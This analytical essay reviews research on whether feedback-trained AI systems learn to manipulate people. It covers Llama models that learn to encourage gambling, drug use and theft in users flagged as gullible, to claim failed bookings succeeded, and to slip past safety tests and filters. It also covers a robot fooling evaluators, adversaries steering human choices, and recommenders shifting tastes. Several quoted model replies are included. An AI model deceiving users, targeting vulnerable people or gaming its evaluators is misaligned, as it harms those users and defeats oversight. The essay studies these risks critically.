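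Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. In the advice setting, GPT-4o-mini did the rating because Llama was not realistic enough. In each round, the researchers counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely without needing two replies to the same prompt. The updated model held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

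The researchers wrote the users' preferences into the rater's instructions. On overspending, the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend." In the booking setting, the user doesn't like errors. The policy did not see these instructions and had to learn the preferences from the ratings. But the booking assistant was told in its own instructions that users would not know about an error unless it told them, so it did not have to discover that weakness.

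### What the model learned

Before training, the model behaved well except in some of the advice conversations and the politics setting, where it already tended to agree with the user. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on.

| Setting | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Discusses the consequences of the harmful behavior | Encourages the behavior, sometimes with practical tips |
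| Booking | Mentions the error | Claims success, casts doubt on the plan, or carries on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice | Mostly harmless, with some exceptions | Leaves out the risks, and many more users go ahead |
| Politics | Often agrees with the user | Agrees with even the most extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to buy more tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory so that nobody would notice. It added, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

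Williams and colleagues found similar increases in three sizes of Google's open Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A simpler algorithm that trained only on the best conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not noticeably increase the harm.

Other experiments have found much smaller effects. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning toward a business goal raised the rate of deception by two percentage points, and training toward honesty lowered it by two. Neither change was statistically clear, though longer training might have had a larger effect.

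### Targeting two users in a hundred

So far, every simulated user was "gameable," meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. This is plausible for bookings, since no user can see the hidden error, but much less so for therapy, because many people trying to stop gambling would resent a chatbot that urged them on. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into gameable users, who rewarded encouragement of harmful behavior, and others, who rewarded being told not to do it.

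The model could tell the groups apart from notes about the user, which were presented as its memory of earlier chats. The notes gave the user's age, job, history and character traits. Claude wrote them, with instructions to imply that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The notes described one gameable smoker as someone who "tends to follow suggestions without questioning."

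Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and to treat the rest appropriately. The harm to gameable users showed little sign of decreasing as the group got smaller.

In a run with 10% gameable users, the researchers compared replies to two versions of a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was afraid of losing his job. He asked whether a small dose would get him through the week. When his notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take it. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it praised him for three days without the drug and suggested exercise or meditation.

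The size of the group matters so little because, in the formula for ideal training, the best policy for each prompt depends only on the rewards for that prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that encouragement earns 4 points more than good advice from gameable users and 4 points less from everybody else. If 2% of users are gameable, encouraging everyone lowers the average reward by 3.84 points. Encouraging only the gameable users raises the average by just 0.08 points, but the advantage on their own prompts is still the full 4 points. Halving the group would leave that advantage unchanged and reduce the number of conversations to learn from, though a product with millions of users would still have plenty.

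The word "gullible" comes close to naming the people who will reward manipulation, so the researchers tried four other kinds of cue, with half of the users gameable:

- **Clear messages:** The model had no notes, but the user's opening message made it fairly obvious which group they belonged to. The model learned the harmful behavior faster than it had with the notes.
- **Ambiguous messages:** The opening message gave little away. The model struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but had no trouble after two.
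- **Identical openings:** Only the user's later messages could reveal the group. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with others.
- **Favorite color:** The notes on gameable users mentioned something red, such as a lucky armband, and the notes on others something blue, such as a stress ball. The model learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users.

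Williams and colleagues suggest that calling a user gullible may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first, so it tried fewer harmful replies.

The results for identical openings show how much targeting depends on clear cues. If only 2% of users had been gameable and the rates had stayed at 75% and 20%, about 93% of the harmful conversations would have been with users who disliked them, and training would have discouraged the behavior. Williams and colleagues also expect the rates to change with the mix of users. Their result with 2% gameable users came from notes that described the user's character fairly openly, and a real chatbot may have much weaker evidence.

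The harm ratings may also have somewhat exaggerated the targeting. GPT-4o-mini rated the replies, and in milder topics such as overeating and overspending, it counted encouragement as harmful only if it could see that the user was gullible. Identical replies to the two groups could therefore have received different scores. The favorite-color version avoids this problem because neither group's notes mentioned gullibility. The model still learned which users to encourage in that version.

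The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it answered, which it had not done during training. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes cited the user's dependence on the chatbot as a reason for the advice. In one extreme case, the notes said that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill this user, and only one of 20 replies advised against taking it. Williams and colleagues are cautious about treating the written reasoning as evidence of intent, because it may not reflect what produced the model's answer.

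In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, models played prosecutors in old London criminal trials and earned reward for persuading a simulated juror. As training went on, the evidence they invented became easier to recognize as false, but the models became worse at recognizing it. A model trained to persuade may therefore state more falsehoods partly because it has become worse at telling which of its claims are true.

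### Tests and filters that missed the problem

A company that trained a model this way would probably test it before release. Williams and colleagues ran two of the sycophancy tests by Sharma and colleagues, along with a toxicity test in which the model completes unfinished sentences. Training often left the scores about the same, even when every user had been gameable. In the therapy setting with 2% gameable users, the trained model's scores did not differ from the starting model's. This makes sense because the test prompts included no notes about a dependent user to set off the behavior.

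The researchers then mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total in some runs. The model did better on the standard tests but remained about as harmful in the therapy setting. A developer who looked only at the test scores would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

Filtering the training data seemed more promising. GPT-4o-mini removed conversations from training if the assistant had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried versions of the filter with a short instruction, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale of harm, as well as a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best.

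In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the seriously harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful. It learned from the borderline cases that remained, and its behavior became more extreme than any of them. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. In one example from Carroll, a user wanted tickets to an international film festival, and the model replied that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The filter let many such replies through, even though its instructions explicitly classified hiding an error from the user as deception.

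Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole, since removing one manipulative behavior leaves the incentive for another in place. But the filter did not cause the model to invent a new tactic, because talking users out of booking was already one of the three things it learned to do without a filter. Once lying was no longer rewarded, this was among the best options left. The setup may even have encouraged it, because each error message ended with an instruction not to suggest a booking after an error, and talking the user out of the trip arguably follows that instruction.

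Changing the reward may work better than filtering. In the courtroom experiments, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward for each manipulative or dishonest strategy that an automated judge found. This cut the average number of such strategies per game by more than half, and reduced coercion more than distortion. Models trained with the penalty ended up less persuasive than models trained without it. The penalty covered only the 11 strategies on the judge's list.

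### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over a group instead of an individual. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates for Congress, or social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members, each of whom chose between two versions. The personas came from characters in popular movies, according to *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. One persona lives in Kansas, loves her dog Toto and hopes to see the Wizard of Oz.

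El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions. The table shows the results of text feedback for two already tuned models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the starting model.

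| Task and model | Win rate against starting model | Share of texts flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Unsupported figures: 5.7% → 7.2%; populist language: 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Unsupported figures: 5.1% → 6.4%; populist language: 23.0% → 25.0% |
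| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Unsupported figures: 1.7% → 4.8%; unsafe encouragement: 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Unsupported figures: 7.8% → 5.5%; unsafe encouragement: 1.0% → 1.4% |

Most of the harmful behaviors became more common, but by less than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. For sales and elections, it also combines figures from different runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from text feedback and amounts to about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024. The judge's results for the starting model varied by more than that from run to run.

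The paper also uses "disinformation" more broadly than usual. The judge flagged any number that did not appear in the source, even if it was true. In one flagged post, the model had changed "at least 78" deaths in a bombing to 80.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models won by similar or larger margins, and misrepresentation and populist language increased again. But on average, unsupported figures in the campaign statements did not increase, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Evidently, winning an audience doesn't require all of these behaviors, and which ones training promotes depends on how the audience is simulated.

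They also tested the sales pitches on real people. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches by the trained and starting versions of Llama, and chose the trained version's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. El and Zou treat the choices as independent, although each person made up to 25 of them, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than they report.

Still, the test suggests that persuasion learned from a simulated audience can work on people. It does not show that deception was responsible. Misleading pitches became only 0.3 percentage points more common. Even if each extra one had raised the chance of winning from 50% to 100%, that would explain less than 0.2 points of the six-point gain. Most of the improvement must have come from something the judge did not flag, such as clearer or livelier writing.

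All the flagged behaviors were already present in the starting models, so this is amplification, and fairly mild amplification at that.

### Simulated and real users

Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated feedback does not represent users in general. They argue that it only has to be plausible for a small minority, because 2% of users was enough for the model to learn targeting. They think some real users would give such feedback because people like to have their views and choices validated, often rate a reply before its harm becomes apparent, and can't see everything the assistant does. A few might also reward bad behavior on purpose.

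The researchers also concede that some details are unrealistic. The simulated booking program failed every time, and in the advice setting, users who took the harmful action always enjoyed it. But they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it does. Repeating the study with real people would be costly and might be unethical. Williams and colleagues instead cite the experiment by Wen and colleagues with human evaluators, but the flaws since found in its reading task weaken that support.

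They add that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This fits their findings, but a handful of cases can't show that the training caused the chatbots' behavior.

The defense works well for the claim that a model can learn to single out a minority, but less well on whether training produces new tactics, because simulated users can mislead us about that in two opposite ways.

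A simulated user learned how people behave mostly from human writing, so it may reward only the kinds of influence that people have already written about. If people have a weakness that nobody has described, the simulated user may not share it, and training on its ratings would then not teach a policy to exploit it. The therapy experiment was even more restricted, because the rater's instructions specified what each user wanted to hear.

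A simulated user may also have weaknesses that no person has, as the automated judge in the Google DeepMind experiment seems to have had. In three of the four settings used by Williams and colleagues, the policy and the rater began as the same Llama model, so the policy may have learned what Llama rates highly. El and Zou raise a similar concern that their audience may have favored pitches written in its own style. A new tactic that earns high ratings in simulation would therefore need testing on people before anyone could conclude that it influences them.

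*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has since measured how far simulated users differ from real ones. The researchers had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks that normally use a simulated customer. They compared these people with 31 language models on a 100-point index of behavior, ratings and task outcomes. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best model scored 76.0. GPT-4o-mini, which El and Zou used to simulate their audience, scored 72.1.

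The simulated customers were too cooperative and rated the assistant more favorably than people did. When it made a mistake, they tended to adapt without objecting. A real traveler might well ask why no confirmation email had arrived, which would make lying about a booking less rewarding. Experiments with simulated users may therefore overstate how rewarding simple deception is.

Simulated users may also differ from each other less than real people do, which matters because targeting depends on such differences. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes the usual role-playing models as predictable and cooperative. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites research showing that tests with simulated users hide differences between demographic groups. Williams and colleagues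 avoided this problem by writing differences into their simulated users, so their experiment doesn't show how easily a model could find vulnerable people in a real population.

Real people also do not divide neatly into gameable and non-gameable. When Carroll presented the research, an audience member asked whether gameability depends on a person's state, since a hungry person is more likely to say yes to bacon. Carroll replied that character traits determined it in the simulation. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that users' compliance varied with appeals to authority, urgency and the example of others, even on comparable tasks, and concluded that vulnerability is not necessarily a fixed trait. A model trained on real feedback might therefore learn to recognize when people are vulnerable, as well as which people are.

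Models could plausibly learn to target vulnerable users from real people's feedback, but the studies with real people do not demonstrate this. Akbulut and colleagues gave their model instructions and did not train it on participants' feedback. Meta and OpenAI trained on real users' reactions, but neither reported comparing how its model treated vulnerable users and others.

### Familiar moves and a learned rule

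The individual tactics in these experiments are all old. People have long told gamblers that their luck is about to change, confirmed arrangements they never made, and talked customers out of things they could not supply. The training method also explored only by random sampling, and reward can reinforce only replies the model samples, so the model must have produced at least mild versions of these replies on its own.

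Training took the model beyond the replies that earned reward. After filtering, examples that were borderline at worst taught it to encourage serious harm. A model trained only in the advice setting also lied in the booking setting, where it had received no training. But neither result comes close to showing a new weakness or a new means of exploiting one. The more extreme replies exploited the same wish for approval by the same means, and lying about a booking is an ordinary lie.

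The rule for when to use these moves is more likely to be new than the moves themselves. In the main experiment, the rule was to encourage harmful behavior in people who depend on the chatbot. But human writing contains plenty of advice on how to pick an easy victim, and models can follow a similar rule even when the experiment doesn't train them on user feedback. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant. In some conversations, a hidden instruction told the model to get the customer to choose an option that it did not recommend by default. Twelve of the 15 used the customer's distress or money troubles to push that option. In one case, an airline customer with very little money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher, and the assistant cited the tight budget as a reason to take the voucher.

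The models exploited only some vulnerabilities, however. Among the nine open models in the study, mentioning money trouble raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points compared with saying that money was no issue, and distress raised it by 6.7 points. Having nobody to talk to made no difference, and customers who admitted to knowing little were exploited slightly less than those who claimed to know a lot. The models seem to have used whatever the customer said that could easily serve as a sales argument, rather than seeking out the weakest person. They had been tuned before the experiment, so we can't tell whether they learned this from human writing or from earlier feedback.

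If Williams and colleagues are right that the word "gullible" initially made their model more careful, then training reversed that tendency rather than just amplifying an existing rule. They could have checked the initial tendency by sampling the starting model many times with both kinds of notes, but they do not report doing so.

The favorite-color experiment is the clearest case. The model learned entirely from feedback to treat people who own red things differently from people who own blue ones, by encouraging the vices of those who own red things. The starting model had no reason to distinguish between the two groups. This is arguably a discovery, since the rule appears neither in human data nor in the base model's behavior.

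Whether the base model could already produce a rule depends on what we count as a single behavior. Suppose it encourages 1% of users, whatever their favorite color. A sample of a few thousand replies would contain many encouraging replies to users who like red. But the chance that it would encourage 20 such users in a row is 1 in 10⁴⁰, so no practical sample would contain the whole pattern. If we counted patterns across many conversations as single behaviors, almost any consistent change in a model would be a discovery, including a habit of greeting every customer by name. It is more useful to ask whether the base model could produce each reply, and to treat the rule as what determines when that reply appears.

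On that view, the color rule is recombination. Training paired a familiar tactic, exploiting people's wish for approval, with a trigger that nobody had used before. The model learned a fact about this group of users that the researchers had created. In a real population, though, feedback could reveal a link that nobody knows about, such as a turn of phrase common among people who will follow bad advice. The model could then find victims in a way no human could, even if it used only ordinary encouragement to influence them.

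## Learners that influenced people without human examples to copy

Language models train on human writing before they receive any feedback, so any tactic they use might come from that writing. A few simpler learning systems have influenced people without training on any text or examples of influence, so they are a cleaner test of what reward can do by itself.

### A hand in front of the camera

The method that became RLHF began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on people's choices instead of a preset score. An agent started by moving at random. From time to time, a person watched two short video clips of its behavior and picked the one closer to the goal. The system fitted a reward model to these choices, trained the agent to maximize the predicted reward, and then showed the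 person new clips. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it held its hand between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it were grasping the object.

The trick worked because a video image is flat, so a hand closed around a ball can look almost the same as a hand hovering well in front of it. The evaluators saw the scene from one fixed position and could not have judged the depth by paying closer attention. Anyone watching from the side would have noticed the gap at once. The trick was probably also easier to learn than grasping, since the hand could be almost anywhere on the line between the camera and the object.

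The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. OpenAI gives only this example and doesn't report how often the problem happened, so the example shows that approval can teach such a trick but not how likely that is. The robot only had to repeat movements that scored well, which required no notion of a camera or a viewer.

Tourists use the same illusion when they pose for photographs as if holding up the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The robot's tactic therefore has a human precedent, even though the robot can't have learned it from people. A language model could also discover a tactic that people already use, so finding the tactic in human text doesn't show that the model copied it.

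### Steering choices in three games

Unlike the robot's designers, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) wanted their programs to influence people. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, they trained the programs to do so and measured how well this worked.

The researchers started with records of people doing a simple task under ordinary conditions. They trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of earlier events, on these records to predict a person's next choice. This network served as a simulated person. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, which controlled part of the task and earned reward when the simulated person did what the researchers wanted. The adversary needed so many attempts that training it on real people would have taken far too long. Finally, they tested the trained adversary on new people recruited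 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

| Task | Adversary's goal | People in the original records | New people tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares | More choices of a target square | 484 | 157 | Target chosen 70% of the time, against 50% for an even split |
| Press a key for one symbol but not for another | More mistakes | 770 | 139 | 11.7 mistakes on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
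| Invest money with a partner | Highest earnings for the partner | 232 | 209 | Partner earned significantly more than one that repaid at random |

In the first task, people repeatedly chose the left or right square and earned a cent for each smiley face. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it could not withhold all rewards from either one.

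In simulations, the adversary got around this rule by first rewarding the target square repeatedly. Once the simulated person had settled there, it placed rewards on the other square, where the person was unlikely to find them. It also rewarded the target less often to save rewards for later, but briefly increased them if the person chose the other square. For simulated people who tended to try the other square once and go straight back, the adversary put a reward on that square just after they left it.

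In the second task, the adversary controlled only the order of the symbols. People had to press a key for nine in ten of the 350 symbols and hold back for the rest. The adversary put more of the rare symbols toward the end, when people made more mistakes on them. It still spread them out, since a cluster would probably have kept people alert. It had no information about how each person was responding, and it caused only about two extra mistakes.

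In each of the investment game's ten rounds, the person received 20 units of money and could pass any part of it to the adversary, which played the partner. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary chose how much to pay back. It repaid generously in the early rounds, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little at the start, it repaid up to 75% to encourage them. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a version whose reward depended on equal earnings. In tests with 155 new people, this version produced a smaller gap in earnings than either the selfish version or random repayment.

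The adversary depended on human data, but the data showed only how people choose. In the original investment games, for example, the partner had repaid at random, so the data contained no exploitative partner to imitate.

Its tactics also suited people in particular. The researchers trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. That adversary got Q-learning to choose the target square 73.4% of the time, but got the simulated people to choose it only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on simulated people got Q-learning to choose it only 55.2% of the time.

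In a statement from CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where he worked, Dezfouli called the implications "potentially quite staggering." But the tasks were very simple, and the choice between two squares meant little to participants, so they had no strong reason to resist the influence.

People can also design tactics like these. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe their entry in an international competition that used the same two-choice task. They based their program on the idea that people are attracted to regular patterns. It rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, and so on, and interrupted the pattern when someone strayed. It placed the other square's rewards where people committed to the target would miss them, or left them until the end. The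 262 people who played against it chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as people did against the learned adversary.

This program beat every other entry. The organizers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, ranks designs based on mathematical models of choice as the best, probably because the paper covers only schedules fixed in advance. Either way, human designers could match the learned adversary, at least on this task.

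The adversary's other tactics are familiar too. Slot machines pay out only some of the time, and swindlers often return a little money before they take a lot. Even hiding the rewards resembles posting a job notice over a holiday weekend when an employer has to advertise the job publicly. Dezfouli and colleagues leave the question of how the adversary's strategies relate to known biases to future research.

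### Choosing when to lie to a team

A more recent experiment, reported in *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), is closer to how people use AI assistants. Twenty-five teams of three students each played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. The students first answered each question separately. They then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right.

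For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. In the remaining 15 rounds, it tried to lower the team's score. It predicted from recent results how the students would divide their points, then calculated whether a lie would do enough damage to justify the loss of trust in later rounds. With 13 teams, it used a small neural network fitted to data from earlier games. With the other 12, it used a simpler formula from psychology, in which trust depends on counts of right and wrong answers.

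The neural network version significantly reduced the teams' average score per round (p < 0.01), while the drop with the formula could have been due to chance (p = 0.12). Teams came to distrust the assistant only after it had made them lose points.

The assistant learned only when to lie. The researchers had programmed how it lied, which was by agreeing with the team's most accurate member whenever that person was wrong, and this was probably the most cunning part of the attack. The study also had no assistant that lied equally often at random times, so some of the damage may have come from the assistant being less accurate, although the difference between the two versions suggests that timing mattered.

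### Recommenders that change what users want

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show someone. If it is rewarded for clicks over a long period, it can do well by finding what the user likes or by changing what the user likes. Two studies with simulated users tested whether systems trained by reinforcement learning would learn to change what users like.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) represented each user's taste as a position on a circle. Users gradually moved toward tastes they expected the system to satisfy. At some positions they chose more predictably, which made them easier to please. The recommender picked from six kinds of list. When trained to maximize long-term engagement, it drove users toward one region of the circle and scored 7.49, compared with 5.71 for a version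 that considered only the next choice.

The researchers then scored the same recommendations against users' original tastes. The long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. The long-term recommender had raised engagement by giving people things they would not originally have wanted. Training it with a penalty for shifting users' tastes reduced engagement to 5.28 but raised its score on the original tastes to 6.21.

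*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a recommender that made 30 suggestions to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Citing research on social media, the researchers assumed that seeing the opposing side's articles made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's. The system learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's side and the next quarter showing mostly articles from the opposing side. In the second half, it showed the now more partisan user articles from their own side. It could not polarize centrist users, and mostly recommended what they already liked.

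The system did not need this manipulative strategy to do well. A simple rule that tried sources at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever had done best, earned similar rewards. Yet the system learned the strategy each time the researchers retrained it.

Neither study influenced a real person, and in both the researchers built in the weakness that the system exploited. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which a system trained by reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate. Like studies with simulated chatbot users, these studies show what a system will do with a weakness it can find, but not whether people have that weakness.

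### From small games to language

Systems trained on reward can therefore learn to influence people without any human examples of influence. The robot did so without anyone intending it, and the adversary had measurable effects on hundreds of people. So imitating human manipulation can't be the only way learning systems come to manipulate people, though language models might be an exception because they learn under very different conditions.

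These learners had far fewer options than a language model has when writing a reply. On each turn, the adversary had four options in the game with two squares and five in the investment game, and the trivia assistant could only lie or tell the truth. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10²⁵⁰ different replies of 50 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the replies that training could ever try.

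How a system explores those options matters even more. In the game with two squares, the adversary picked an option at random in a tenth of its training steps, so it kept trying all four, including those that had looked useless so far. A language model usually explores by sampling from its own probabilities. It may therefore never try a rare tactic that the reweighting formula would favor, in which case reward can't reinforce it.

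Another difference is that the robot began with random movements and had no established way to get approval from its evaluators, whereas a language model can already win approval with flattery and reassurance. The lack of human habits makes these experiments clean evidence against copying, but it also gave the learners a stronger incentive to find their own tactics.

The political recommender learned to manipulate even though a harmless rule did about as well. A slight advantage could have been enough, because Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately used a form of Q-learning that is mathematically guaranteed to approach the best strategy. Language model training has no such guarantee and can stop at flattery.

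Other differences favor language models. They start with extensive knowledge of what people fear and want, while the adversary had to learn this from records of button presses. A popular chatbot also has hundreds of millions of users, so the number of trials need not be a serious limit. The robot learned from the same kind of feedback as many chatbots. If a chatbot's raters have a blind spot, this feedback will reward whatever exploits it. The software assistant that hid its error messages would earn approval much as the robot did by hiding the gap behind its hand.

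Most of the adversary's success came from timing, and each of its moves was ordinary. The closest parallel would be a chatbot that learned when to send ordinary messages. For example, a chatbot that talks to someone for months might learn to praise them freely at first and then only occasionally, so that they keep coming back. The base model could have written each of those messages, but their timing might come entirely from reward.

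To learn such a schedule, the chatbot would need to be rewarded for what happens over many conversations with the same person. The experiments with simulated users mostly rewarded single replies or short exchanges, and training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable. The adversary could practice whole sessions on a simulated person because the simulation was accurate enough for the tactics to work on real people. Simulated chatbot users still behave quite differently from real ones, so a schedule that worked in simulation might fail with real people.

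## Stronger persuasion without new tactics

Evidence that models persuade better than people doesn't show that they use different tactics. A chatbot that changes more minds than people do may have found a tactic that people don't use, or it may use the same tactics faster and with more facts available.

The evidence that AI models persuade better is recent. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found no clear difference between a Claude 3.5 Sonnet chatbot and the human alternative, either immediately or five weeks later. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models in surveys of 19,145 people and found that the models changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did.

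### Chatbots against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models against much stronger competition, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a persuader for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was a person or one of several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and participants did not know which. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

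| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

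The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics themselves and competed for a top prize of £1,000. After allowing for chance, the researchers found nobody among the 275 people in the first two experiments who did as well as the models did on average.

The fourth experiment measured donations of real money. The team hired 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for the charity Save the Children. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. On average, those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, while those who talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more.

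Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Among the 2,782 participants who rated the proposals again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the canvassers nor the model had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

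### The same models at human speed

In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. For the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the models write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters had. They also invited 43 debaters back for about eight hours of coaching, where they could talk with the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations.

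The models led the coached debaters by 4.1 points without restrictions but tied them when restrictions applied, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

If the models' lead had come from an unfamiliar turn of phrase or kind of appeal, we would expect some of that lead to remain in a 50-word message. Despite the tie, the restricted models and the debaters may have used different tactics that worked equally well, and an unfamiliar tactic might need more than 50 words. The experiment also limited speed and length together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Still, the result gives us no reason to think the models used tactics unknown to the debaters.

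The coaching results fit this reading. After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Skilled persuaders who could read the AI's replies at leisure might have picked up a clever trick, but they could not match its speed. The software also handicapped them by blocking pasting and preventing them from typing while they waited for an answer. A campaign with a file of prepared arguments might close some of the gap without any new tactic.

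### Many claims, some of them false

Hackenburg and colleagues think the models are more persuasive mainly because they supply more information. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted ones about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect (R² = 0.89). Averaging hides most of the differences between conversations, so this result does not show that counting claims would predict whether a particular person changes their mind.

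The number of claims does not fully explain persuasiveness either. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, so the debaters must have gone from about three claims to between four and five. The restricted models made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but were no more persuasive. The debaters' individual claims seem to have been more persuasive, perhaps because they chose facts that answered the other person's doubts.

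The researchers can't say why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the point that matters to a particular person. People may also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. That would be a real weakness, but not a new one. Debaters have long used the term "Gish gallop" for making more claims than an opponent can check.

Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and with as strong a feeling of having learned something. If these participants had been rating replies for training, they would probably have rewarded false claims about as much as true ones.

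An AI can also be more persuasive because its audience believes it is an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model discussed questions with participants, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking with a chatbot and others with a person. Those who thought they were talking with a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whom they were talking with, which should have reduced this effect, though some participants may have guessed.

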